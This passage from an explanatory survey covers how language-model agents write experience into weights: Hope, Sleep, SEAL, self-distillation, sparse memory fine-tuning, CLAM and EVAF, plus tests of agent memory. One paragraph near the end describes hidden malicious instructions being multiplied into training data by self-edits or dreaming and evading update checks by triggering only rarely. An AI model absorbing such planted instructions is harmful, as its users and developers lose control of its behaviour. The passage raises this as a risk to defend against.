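Hope combines a continuum memory system with a version of Titans that modifies itself. As the model reads, this version updates the weights that turn a token into a key and a value, along with its learning rate and the rate at which its memory fades. The Titans part is small and learns by a complex rule, while the blocks after it are large and learn by a simple one. The Hope-Attention variant uses ordinary attention instead of Titans. Google's later Sleep method builds on Hope by adding distillation and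 training on text that the model generates.

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 760 million weights on 30 billion tokens and models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The table's first two columns show average accuracy in percent on eight tests of language and common sense. The other two columns show results from separate models that had to find either a single number or one of several similar entries in a text of 16,000 tokens. RWKV-7 is a design without attention that uses a fixed-size memory.

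| Model | Eight tests, 760 million | Eight tests, 1.3 billion | Single number | Similar entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.1 | 53.4 | 94.2 | 61.4 |
| RWKV-7 | 50.6 | 55.3 | 12.6 | 9.6 |
| Titans | 51.7 | 56.8 | 75.4 | 8.2 |
| Hope | 52.3 | 58.0 | 78.2 | 14.8 |
| Hope-Attention | Not reported | Not reported | 94.4 | 60.8 |

Hope had the best averages on the eight tests, but it was far worse than a transformer at finding exact details, especially among similar entries. A transformer keeps every token in its cache, while Hope has to compress them. Hope-Attention did about as well as the transformer, so the slower blocks made little difference on these tasks.

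When the researchers removed the continuum memory system from Hope, accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 58.1% to 57.3%. When they held the weights that produce the values fixed, it fell to 55.1%. So Hope's self-modifying part contributes more to its accuracy on these tests than its range of speeds does. But the tests don't measure how well a model remembers over time, which is what the slower blocks are for.

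To test continual learning, the researchers converted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights by giving their feedforward blocks different update intervals and training them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then learned to sort customers' questions into 150 categories, banking questions into 77, and encyclopedia entries into 70, with new categories arriving over time. Hope did better than the same Llama models learning from examples in their context window, elastic weight consolidation, and InCA, a method with a separate external learner. These tests are class-incremental, so beating elastic weight consolidation is weak evidence, and the researchers did not compare Hope with replay.

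In a more informative test, the models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, a language with about 200 speakers in Indonesia, into English. Ordinary in-context learning worked well when the models learned each language separately, but when they learned one after the other, its performance fell almost to the level reached without any lessons. Each added level of memory recovered some of the loss, and with three levels, Hope nearly matched the results of in-context learning on the separate languages.

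Hope also kept its accuracy on questions about texts of up to 10 million tokens, while Titans got worse beyond about 1 million. Both had been trained on this kind of question, and without such training their scores can fall sharply.

### Extra passes over recent text

A model that updates its weights as it reads has little time to work out what the text implies. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a pause. Its models combine attention with fast weights, which are grids of numbers that change with each token, much like the memory in Titans. When the context window is full, the model stops reading and goes over the window's text several times, updating the fast weights with each pass. It then clears the attention cache and continues reading. Later answers need only one pass, because the model has already done the extra work.

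To test whether the passes do more than store text, the researchers used a puzzle in which a row of 24 cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step according to a fixed rule. The model read four such rows, losing access to each before reading the next, and then had to give the value that the first cell of each row would have after 32 steps. Adding steps requires more calculation but no more storage. The model solved about 10% of the puzzles with one pass, which is close to guessing, about 20% with two, and more than 30% with three or four. It was therefore limited by how much it could compute before it lost the text, not by how much it could store.

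Extra passes also helped language models with arithmetic problems hidden in 2,000 to 3,300 tokens of text. The table shows percent accuracy by the number of calculations a problem requires.

| Model | Passes | Six calculations | Eight calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron, 2 billion weights | 1 | 74.2 | 35.1 |
| Jet-Nemotron, 2 billion weights | 6 | 81.2 | 38.8 |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion weights | 1 | 41.9 | 21.0 |
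| Ouro, 1.4 billion weights | 4 | 61.5 | 27.2 |

In these problems, the question came before the text, so the model knew what to look for. An agent that consolidates Monday's log doesn't know what will go wrong on Thursday. Lee and colleagues tested a situation closer to this with another puzzle. The model read up to 75 shuffled links that formed a circle, and learned where to start and how many links to follow only after reading them. Four passes helped here too, and only the model with four passes made any progress on questions that required following 16 links.

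The fast weights start from zero with every new text. They outlast the attention cache, but they are lost when the session ends unless the software saves them.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, tried the same idea on ordinary transformers. These have no fast weights, so after every 256 tokens the model makes extra passes over them to improve what it has stored about them in its attention cache. The model keeps the whole text. The largest models had 1.2 billion weights.

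The models read code from projects started in 2025, after their training data was collected. A model with one extra pass needed 2.1 times less text to predict the code as well as an ordinary model did after 16,000 tokens, and a model with three extra passes needed 2.4 times less. The advantage appeared only after the first pause and grew as the text got longer. Here the pause makes the model better at learning from the text it is reading, but nothing moves into longer-lasting storage.

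### Costs, sizes and separate copies

In both studies, a model that makes four passes takes roughly four times as much computation to train. The transformers with pauses also take about four times as long to read a prompt before they produce the first word. The pauses slow the rest of the answer much less, by less than 8% after a prompt of 128,000 tokens, and an agent could schedule them while it waits for a tool.

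A fair comparison would let the ordinary model use the extra computation too. Lee and colleagues don't make one, but their results allow a rough check. A model with four passes that trained on 33 billion tokens averaged 58.6% on six short tests. An ordinary model of the same size that trained on 99 billion tokens, which takes less computation, averaged 62.3%. The tests are too short to trigger a pause, so they don't measure learning from long texts. They do show what developers give up by using computation for extra passes instead of more data.

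On the same six tests, the 1.3-billion-weight Hope averaged 60.0%, about two points less than that ordinary model, a slightly smaller transformer trained on about as many tokens. The training data differed, and the newer transformer had several other improvements, so this doesn't show that Hope's design is worse. But it suggests that Hope beat the transformer in its own experiments partly because that transformer was weak.

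All of these models are small. Kimi K3, an open model released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, about 2,000 times as many as the largest Hope model that Behrouz and colleagues trained from scratch. Learning at several speeds might help a large model more, because it has more capacity to divide among them, or less, because it already learns well from its context window.

Models that change their weights during use are also harder to serve to many people. A company can run one frozen model for all its users, but if the model learns from what each user writes, each user needs a separate copy of the weights that change. TTT-E2E, a form of test-time training, updates some of a model's feedforward weights. For a model with 3 billion weights, Lee and colleagues estimate that each conversation needs about 1.3 gigabytes for the changed weights, in addition to 2.5 gigabytes for the attention cache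 at 8,000 tokens. For a thousand simultaneous users, the changed weights alone would take up about 1.3 terabytes.

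## How can experience be written into a model's weights?

The most direct method is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small amount of new text, such as the coding agent's log from Monday. With fine-tuning alone, the model tends to learn the wording without being able to use the information, and to lose part of what it knew before. Later methods rewrite the experience before training on it, restrict which weights can change, or have a second network produce an adapter without any training on the experience. Some work far better than plain fine-tuning, but nearly all the experiments used small models, and the best results usually came from combining new weights with retrieval.

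### Why training on the raw text fails

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on short passages. The model could easily answer questions about a passage when it was in the context window. Without the passage in context, it answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and 33.5% after.

Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the passage token by token, and the model can get better at that without getting better at anything else. If the software team trains its model on "a test run left the test database locked", the model becomes more likely to complete that sentence, but not necessarily more likely to look for a lock when a deployment times out. The reversal curse is another example of this problem. The theorem behind the memo argument assumes a training procedure that reliably finds the rule behind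 the examples, and fine-tuning on raw text often doesn't do that.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) measured the forgetting. A model with 1.3 billion weights learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with only paraphrases of a single fact in each training step. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions, fell by 89%.

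Training an adapter instead of the whole model reduced the loss only to 71%. An adapter leaves the original weights untouched, but it is active for every question, including those unrelated to the new facts, so it can change the old answers too. Removing it restores the old answers but also erases the new facts.

### SEAL: rewriting the text before training on it

Zweiger and colleagues built SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs) on the idea that students often learn more from their own notes than from rereading a textbook. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in this case is a list of the passage's implications. The software trains an adapter on the list and the passage, then tests the updated model on questions about the passage with neither text in the prompt.

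The software also uses the answers to train the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits, the software tests each one separately, and the model is then fine-tuned to write more like the most successful. Two rounds were enough. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage and on 200 passages together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
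|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

A useful self-edit for the coding agent might include the sentence "If a deployment times out, check whether the test database is locked." This states the lesson in the form the agent will need. Part of SEAL's gain comes from writing more, since simply asking the model for longer self-edits also helped.

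SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting. When the model learned a series of passages one at a time, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that measures each self-edit's effect before accepting it, and rejects or scales down edits that do too much damage.

The method is also slow to train, because testing one self-edit means fine-tuning and evaluating a whole model. At 30 to 45 seconds each, the 500 self-edits in the two rounds take about four to six hours. Each passage must also come with questions and correct answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself while the passage is in its context, but a model that misunderstood the passage would probably write questions with the same mistake.

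### Self-distillation: learning from a better-informed copy

A model often performs well with an example in its context window and badly without one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this difference as a training signal. The same model plays two roles. The teacher sees the task $x$ and a demonstration $c$ of how to solve it, and the student sees only the task. The student writes an answer $y$, and training adjusts its weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. This is equivalent to rewarding each answer by

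$$r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the answer.

Suppose a deployment times out. Without the deployment's logs, the coding agent's model suggests checking the network 80% of the time and checking for a lock 15% of the time. With the logs in its context window, the figures are 10% and 85%. Suggesting the lock gets a reward of log(0.85/0.15) = 1.7, and suggesting the network gets log(0.10/0.80) = −2.1. Training on these rewards makes the model suggest the lock more often when it doesn't have the logs.

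Self-distillation trains a model on its own answers, and the teacher's answers are also close to what the model would normally write. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate text it might never have written, which can require larger changes. In a test on choosing software tools, the teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a fine-tuned model. When a model learned to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medical cases in turn, self-distillation preserved each skill while the model learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill fell as soon as training on the next one began.

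Self-distillation depends on a good teacher. In the tool test, the demonstration raised the model's success rate from 42% to 100%. But if the coding agent can't work out a rule while reading its logs, the student can learn little from the teacher. Self-distillation is therefore of limited help when a model reasons poorly from its notes, which is when proponents of the memo argument want to train weights.

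*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes that the demonstration also determines how much probability the teacher leaves for old behaviour. If a teacher stops suggesting network faults after reading about locks, it would train the student to stop suggesting them too. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues found that a teacher given too much information stops expressing doubt, and that the performance of students trained on its output fell by up to 40% on unfamiliar problems.

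### Sparse memory fine-tuning: changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues try to prevent forgetting by choosing which weights to train. Their language model has a memory layer with a million slots in place of one feedforward layer. For each token, each of the memory layer's four search heads picks the 32 slots whose keys best match the input, and the layer combines the contents of those slots. Different topics therefore use partly different weights.

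Training every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots do general work such as handling grammar. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. It borrows the score from search engines, which rank words in the same way:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{b_i+1}$$

Here $c_i$ is how many times the new text uses slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference collection, and $b_i$ is how many of those batches use the slot. Suppose the log of Monday's failure makes 10,000 uses of slots and the collection has 1,000 batches. A grammar slot accounts for 200 of the uses but appears in 900 of the batches, so it scores 0.02 × log(1,001/901) = 0.002. Another slot accounts for 50 uses and appears in four batches, so it scores 0.005 × log(1,001/5) = 0.026. The second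 slot scores higher, so training changes it but not the first.

In the trivia experiment, training only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step reduced the drop in NaturalQuestions performance to 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. Part of the difference came from using a simpler training algorithm that suited the sparse method better, but the sparse method still forgot less than the others when all used the same algorithm. The comparison did not include replay, which Lin and colleagues consider too inefficient once a model has a lot of experience to rehearse.

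Most existing models have no memory layers, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) shows that developers can add them to a finished model. The model then forgets less but also learns the new task less well. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), full fine-tuning on medical questions reached 39.8% accuracy, an adapter 39.0% and one sparse version 36.9%. On unrelated trivia questions, full fine-tuning lost 9.3 points, the adapter 6 and the sparse version about 1. A developer who cares mainly about the new task would still choose full fine-tuning.

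### Google's Sleep method

The Hope model has blocks that update at different intervals, and each update can overwrite what the block learned before. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz and colleagues add a pause before each update, during which the model copies the block's knowledge into new weights in the next slower block. They call this memory consolidation and compare it to the deeper stages of sleep. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method to a wider audience in October 2026.

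The new weights form an expert. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer consists of several small networks, called experts, and a router decides which of them process each token. The added experts are low-rank, which means they have few weights, like an adapter. Consolidation then takes four steps:

1. The software computes the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds an empty expert to the next slower block.
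3. It trains this expert by distillation. The teacher is the model in its old state. The student is the model as it will be after the update, plus the new expert. All other weights stay frozen, so the expert has to supply whatever the update would erase.
4. It applies the update, switches on the new expert, and resets any experts that the fast block had received in earlier pauses.

Suppose the coding agent's model has blocks that update every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. Monday's failure enters the fastest block at token 43,000. At token 44,000, before that block updates again, the software copies the block's knowledge into an expert in the middle block. At token 50,000, when the middle block is due to update, the software copies the middle block's knowledge, including that expert's, into an expert in the slowest block.

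The model receives no outside text during the pause, so the teacher generates the material. As in self-distillation, the student writes its own text and learns from the teacher's probabilities. Behrouz and colleagues found that a student could store the knowledge this way without learning to use it, so they added an imitation reward. The student sees the beginning of a text by the teacher and has to continue it. Training maximises

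$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(y)\bigr] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(y)\bigr]$$

where $D$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's for the text $y$, $r$ is the imitation reward and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Half of the reward might depend on whether the two continuations mean the same, and half on how many tokens differ. If the teacher writes "check for a database lock" and the student writes "check for a network fault", two of five words differ and the meaning is wrong. The reward is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, as long as the difference is small enough to earn anything for wording.

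### Dreaming on self-generated data

The second stage of Sleep, called dreaming, is a modified version of SEAL. The model generates training texts, or dreams, about recent material, and the software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each dream it selects. A dream gets a reward of 1 if the copy trained on it does better on a test and 0 otherwise, and the model learns to produce more dreams like the successful ones.

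Behrouz and colleagues made two main changes. First, while the model generates a dream, the router adds a random expert to those it would normally choose. This brings in unrelated knowledge and is meant to reveal new connections. Second, the software discards most dreams before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning a copy of the model for every dream takes a lot of computation. It keeps the dreams that would change the model's weights most, along with a few random ones for variety. In the puzzle test described below, it discarded 45 of 60 dreams per task.

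Like SEAL, Dreaming depends on graded tests. The coding agent could use the success or failure of a deployment as its test, but much of what an agent experiences has no such result.

### What each stage of Sleep adds

Behrouz and colleagues tested consolidation without dreaming on the three sorting tasks used to test Hope (CLINC, Banking and DBpedia). In Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, this form of consolidation was more accurate than in-context learning, elastic weight consolidation, the external learner InCA and Hope without distillation. These tests, like the earlier ones, did not compare it with replay.

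Consolidation also helped the model answer questions about long medical records and research papers, and find facts hidden in long texts. Adding consolidation stages improved the results, but more frequent updates to the slowest block made them worse. In the test with two unfamiliar languages, ordinary fine-tuning made the model forget at least one of them so badly that it did worse on that language than with in-context learning.

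The mathematics results below are for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. AIME and HMMT are competitions for school students. The figures are percentages of problems solved, averaged over 16 attempts. On-policy self-distillation resembles the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, using worked solutions as the demonstrations.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 | 68.1 | 42.4 |
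| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.5 | 66.4 | 43.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 76.4 | 68.1 | 44.9 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 76.6 | 67.4 | 45.1 |
| Sleep without new experts | 78.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 |
| Sleep without the imitation reward | 76.8 | 67.9 | 45.0 |
| Sleep | 79.2 | 69.0 | 46.1 |

Sleep scored highest on all three tests, but its largest lead over self-distillation, 2.6 points, amounts to less than one problem on a year's 30-problem AIME. The new experts added about 1 point per test. They are meant to prevent forgetting, which these tests don't measure, so the scores may not reflect their main benefit.

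Each training step of Sleep takes about four times as long as one of ordinary fine-tuning. But Behrouz and colleagues report that fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as Sleep to reach the same scores.

They tested the full method, with dreaming, on SEAL's task of answering questions about a passage that is no longer available.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
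| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Sleep without the random expert | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Sleep | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the gain on this task comes from dreaming. Without it, Sleep scores only 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. Even with dreaming, Sleep scores only 2 to 3 points higher than SEAL. The model trained on the 200 passages together, so the table doesn't show whether Sleep prevents the gradual forgetting that occurred with SEAL when passages arrived one at a time.

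The last test used eight simple ARC puzzles, chosen because a model with a billion weights could solve them after the right training. With five attempts at each puzzle, SEAL succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%) and Sleep in 32 (80%). When the model instead learned from examples in its context window, it solved none of the puzzles, though today's large models solve much harder ones that way.

### CLAM: an adapter without training on the experience

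All the methods so far train weights while the agent is in use. In *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, Suri and Manocha (2026) move that training before deployment. Their system, CLAM (Carried Latent Adapter Memory), has a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. Developers train the hypernetwork once, and it can then turn a user's past conversations into an adapter in about ten seconds without further training.

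The hypernetwork keeps a set of slots, each a list of numbers. It reads the sessions in order and updates the slots after each one:

$$Q_t = \mathrm{norm}\bigl((1-g_t)\,Q_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t\bigr)$$

Here $Q_{t-1}$ is the old content, $x_t$ is what the network extracted from the new session using the old content as context, and "norm" keeps the numbers from growing. Each slot has its own gate $g_t$, between 0 and 1. Ignoring the normalisation, a slot whose gate stays at 0.1 keeps about 35% of its old content after ten sessions, and one whose gate stays at 0.5 keeps about 0.1%. Some slots can therefore hold lasting facts while others store recent events. After the last session, the network converts the slots into an adapter, whose size doesn't depend on the number of sessions.

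To train the hypernetwork, Suri and Manocha generated about 900,000 artificial conversation histories with questions. A teacher answered with the whole history in its context window, and the model had to give the same answers using only the adapter. This is also distillation, but it trains the hypernetwork to write memories.

An adapter can't hold every name and date, so CLAM also has an episodic buffer, an ordinary vector search over the old conversations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on LoCoMo and on LongMemEval-S, whose histories are about 4.5 times longer.

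| Model and test | Adapter only | Buffer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, LoCoMo | 21.9 | 40.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, LoCoMo | 22.0 | 40.6 | 51.6 |
| Mistral-7B, LoCoMo | 23.8 | 47.7 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, LongMemEval-S | 15.6 | 35.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongMemEval-S | 15.0 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LongMemEval-S | 15.6 | 46.8 | 53.2 |

Retrieval alone scores about twice as high as the adapter alone, or higher. Adding the adapter to retrieval clearly helps on LoCoMo, raising scores by 7 to 11 points. The gains on LongMemEval-S are smaller and could be due to chance, because that test has only 173 questions.

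The adapter is most useful when the search fails. It added 12 to 15 points on the 36% of LoCoMo questions for which the buffer missed the relevant passage. When the researchers put the right passages into the context window, the adapter still added about 5 points with two of the models and nothing with the third. So it usually adds a little information that even a perfect search would not supply.

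The fact-extraction system Mem0 almost matched CLAM on LoCoMo with Qwen (50.4%) and scored higher on LongMemEval-S (49.7%), but it took about 20 times as long to build its memory.

CLAM also needs less storage than TTT-E2E to serve many users. Its adapter for Qwen takes up about 7 megabytes, while TTT-E2E changes about 1.3 gigabytes of weights per conversation.

### EVAF: choosing what to write

CLAM passes every session through the same network. EVAF (Echo-Valence Attractor Field), which Han (2026), in *EVAF*, describes as a protocol for studying consolidation, instead writes only selected experiences into an adapter. Each sentence that the model reads gets a score for surprise and one for valence, a separate program's estimate of how emotionally charged it is. The gate combines them:

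$$P_{\text{write}} = \sigma\bigl(k_v(V-\tau_v)\bigr)\cdot\sigma\bigl(k_s(S-\tau_s)\bigr)$$

$V$ is the valence, $S$ is the surprise, and $\tau_v$ and $\tau_s$ are their thresholds. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between each score and its threshold into a number between 0 and 1, and $k_v$ and $k_s$ set how sharply it does so. A sentence passes if the product of the two numbers exceeds 0.55. Two factors of 0.8 pass with a product of 0.64, but 0.95 for surprise and 0.5 for valence fail with 0.48. A random session number would score high on surprise but probably fail on valence. A dry but important error message might also fail on valence, so emotion is a questionable guide for a coding agent.

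Once four sentences have passed, the software trains the adapter for five steps on those four and four random older ones, with a penalty for moving the weights far. In a test with 210 sentences, it typically did this three to eight times.

Han's test-retest protocol measures a model's surprise before and after each training round, changing only the adapter. In the reference runs, surprise about the new sentences fell in all 22 rounds, across four models. This is a weak test, because a model should be better at predicting a sentence it has just trained on. Testing on the replayed sentences is weak for the same reason.

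A better test uses sentences that the model never trained on. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, average surprise at 30 such sentences fell by 16% over the whole run. Without replay it rose by 34%, and without the penalty it rose by 7%. So replay and the penalty helped the model learn something general instead of just the training sentences. But with TinyLlama, a model about nine times larger, surprise at the unseen sentences rose by 8% even with the full method, a failure that checking only the trained sentences would have missed.

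Han also tested whether the experiences changed how a model writes. After reading facts about a person, GPT-2 used related words in 54% of its free texts, compared with 1% before. The result varied so much across four runs that it was not statistically significant. Retrieval was better at recognising the exact facts, as Han expected.

### Where weights beat retrieval

The two columns for single memories in the CLAM table don't show how much scores varied by type of question. On LoCoMo questions about a single fact, the buffer alone scored 52% to 59% and the adapter alone about 28%. On open-domain questions, which combine the conversations with general knowledge, the adapter alone scored 3 to 8 points higher than the buffer alone with all three models. The answer to such a question is rarely written in any one passage, so a search usually can't find it.

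Facts that change are harder for an adapter. On LongMemEval-S questions about updated facts, adding the adapter to the buffer lowered the score with two of the three models. The difference was only two or three questions, but old information in an adapter would lower the score, because the model can't identify which conversation it came from.

*ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of memory for problem solving. Its agent makes up to five attempts at a problem and reflects on its mistakes after each failure. Agents tend to repeat the same reflections, so the researchers fine-tuned an adapter on about 500 problems paired with lists of likely mistakes. Before each attempt, this separate model suggests what could go wrong. The alternative method searches for solutions to similar problems and copies them into the context window.

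The trained adapter beat retrieval on programming tasks, and it beat most of the other methods on questions that combine several facts. Retrieved solutions mattered more in mathematics, perhaps because a solution to a similar problem often shows the exact steps to take. Even there, using the adapter and retrieval together worked better than retrieval alone.

The adapter in ParamMem learned from a prepared set of problems, not from the agent's own history, so it is closer to general advice than to a record of experience. Its advantage may come from giving the agent more varied ideas to try. Across five sets of problems, agents with more varied reflections tended to do better, with an average correlation of 0.76. Another system, *ReTTT* (2026), writes an agent's own reflections into weights, but those weights last for only a single task.

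These results broadly fit the advice in the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), which recommends storing general rules and habits in the weights, and keeping information as text when users must be able to check its source. For example, the coding agent's habit of looking for a lock could go into the weights, while the name of the colleague whose script caused Thursday's failure should stay in the log.

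### What is hard to undo

Adding weights delays forgetting, but the model grows. In Sleep, a block's experts are reset only after the block has transferred its knowledge to a slower one. The slowest block has no slower one to transfer to, so its experts are never reset. With the intervals in the example, that block gains one expert every 10,000 tokens, or 1,000 experts in 10 million tokens. If the model's internal vectors have 4,096 numbers and an expert is 64 units wide, each expert has about 524,000 weights, so 1,000 of them have more than half a billion. The experiments used only five added blocks. Developers can reserve space in advance, but it will eventually run out, and the model must then grow again or start overwriting existing weights.

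CLAM avoids growth by keeping its slots the same size, so it has to forget. Full fine-tuning has trouble with long histories too. Without retrieval, it scored 33% to 39% on part of LoCoMo, well above CLAM's adapter, but only 5% to 8% on the longer histories of LongMemEval-S. Some of that drop may be due to less training, since Suri and Manocha trained on the longer histories twice and the shorter ones eight times.

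Weights are also harder to inspect than notes, and *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) lists the credibility of memory in weights as an open problem. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), developers need to check whether a fact is stored correctly, where it is stored, whether they can change it precisely, and whether the change affects related facts. Even the first check is difficult, because developers have to question the model, and whether it answers correctly may depend on how the question is worded.

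A team using CLAM can remove the name of the colleague whose script locked the database by deleting Thursday's log and, in seconds, building a new adapter from the remaining sessions. With Sleep, the old state of the model is the teacher for the next one, so Thursday's session may have influenced every later consolidation. The safest remedy is to restore a copy of the model from before Thursday and repeat everything since without that log.

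Malicious instructions cause the same problem, and the newer methods could make it worse. A model that writes out implications of what it reads, as in SEAL and in dreaming, may turn one hidden instruction into several training examples. A check like the one in *STABLE* blocks updates that lower test scores, but an instruction that takes effect only in rare situations may not lower them. If the team discovers the attack months later, it needs a clean copy of the model and the original logs to repair the damage.

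## Do these memory systems make agents learn better over time?

When a task depends on something that happened earlier, an agent with a memory system usually does better than the same agent without one. It much less often beats an agent that keeps its raw history. On new kinds of task, notes have so far brought little or no measurable benefit, while training the weights clearly helped in the first benchmark to score both on one scale. Memory can also do harm, because notes go out of date and past successes can teach an agent to take risks.

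### Why recall tests don't show learning

LoCoMo and LongMemEval, the two most common tests of agent memory, consist of questions about long conversations. A high score shows that the system can find what someone said, but not that an agent acts better as a result. The coding agent might correctly answer "What caused Monday's failure?" and still not check for a lock on Thursday.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists four steps at which a memory can fail. The store has to preserve the information, the search has to find it, the agent has to use it, and using it has to improve the result. Recall tests mostly cover the first two steps, and they can miss failures even at the first. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary may drop the exact identifier that a later action needs and still score well on recall overall.

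Mishra and Mishra (2026) measured the third step in *When Does Memory Help?*. In their benchmark, a simulated user gives an agent a value in one session, such as an agreed refund, and tells it not to act yet. In a later session, the agent has to call a tool with that value, which appears nowhere else. Agents without memory never succeeded. In the hardest version, the user changes the value before the agent has to use it. Vector search put the latest value into the context window in 55 of these cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true number may be slightly higher than 30, because the automatic check sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted.

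Other benchmarks test somewhat more than recall. MemoryAgentBench supplies information piece by piece and includes facts that change, but according to *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026), it still mainly tests whether a system can recover what it stored. *Harness the Memory* (2026) found that four benchmarks each covered only some of eight demands that a long-running agent faces, including resolving contradictions, learning from failed attempts and forgetting.

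A test of learning needs a stream of tasks with feedback, in which earlier tasks contain something useful for later ones. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) built such streams in six fields, from software engineering to poker, for *Continual Learning Bench*. In the database task that Anthropic also used, the tables and columns have cryptic names. The agent can make up to 15 queries for each of 40 questions and gets a higher reward for using fewer. An agent that remembers what the names mean needs fewer queries over time. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables, so the agent also has to notice that some of its knowledge is out of date. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) similarly varies the topic, the workflow or the whole environment during a stream.

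### Four controls for a fair test

An agent that isn't learning can still improve its score if the later tasks are easier, or score highly if its model is strong enough to do the tasks without the experience. Each of the following controls rules out a different explanation, other than learning, for a good score.

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same agent, with its memory wiped before each task | The model could already do the tasks |
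| The whole history in the context window | The information helped, but the memory system added nothing |
| Plain search in the raw logs | Consolidation added nothing to search |
| The same amount of computation | The system did better because it processed more text |

Asawa and colleagues use the first control to calculate what they call gain:

$$g = \frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{wiped}}}$$

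Here $r_{\text{memory}}$ is the agent's average score with its memory, $r_{\text{wiped}}$ is its average when it starts every task afresh, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. Suppose the coding agent completes 12 of 20 deployments with its memory wiped and 15 with its memory intact. Its gain is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, so memory provided 37.5% of the possible improvement. Dividing by the room for improvement makes it fairer to compare strong and weak models.

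Researchers rarely give the systems they compare equal amounts of computation. Asawa et al. and Mishra & Mishra at least report what each system cost to run, so readers can see whether the systems that scored better also cost more.

### Recall and cost

*Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system with six mechanisms modelled on human memory. These include consolidating memories on a schedule, letting unimportant ones fade, and making new general knowledge available only after a delay. On the version of LongMemEval with 475 conversations per question, the system answered 70.1% of questions correctly, compared with 71.2% for plain vector search over the raw conversations. The difference could easily be due to chance. The system retrieved 35 entries per question and the plain search only 10, so the system wasn't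 at a disadvantage in how much it could read.

It did control the size of the store, since the 70.1% accuracy came from a store limited to 200,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to 65.6% with a limit of 115,000 tokens and to 38.8% with 25,000. The method of consolidation also mattered. On the shorter version of the test, with about 50 conversations per question, removing near-duplicates scored 76.8%, close to the 78.4% of plain search. Merging related memories into summaries scored 48.4%, because the summaries had lost details needed to answer the questions.

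Kerestecioglu and colleagues argue that LongMemEval is an unfavourable test for their system because its conversations contain few repetitions and no contradictions. Two of the system's six mechanisms therefore had nothing to act on. They got a better result with 120,000 events from the public issue tracker of VSCode, a program for editing code. Of the events the system kept, 97.2% were relevant to later activity, compared with 75.4% when it kept everything, and the store was 58% smaller. This shows that the system selects events well, but no agent used the store for a task, so the result doesn't show that it improves an agent's work.

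Mishra and Mishra compared several designs on success and cost, using an agent that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. The middle column below shows the range across three fields (customer support, IT operations and personal assistance) for tasks in which a fact had changed. The costs are for simple customer support tasks.

| Memory | Success after a change, in percent | Dollars per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
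| None | 0 | 0.46 |
| Full history | 95–100 | 1.26 |
| Vector search | 35–70 | 0.73 |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 70–100 | 0.95 |
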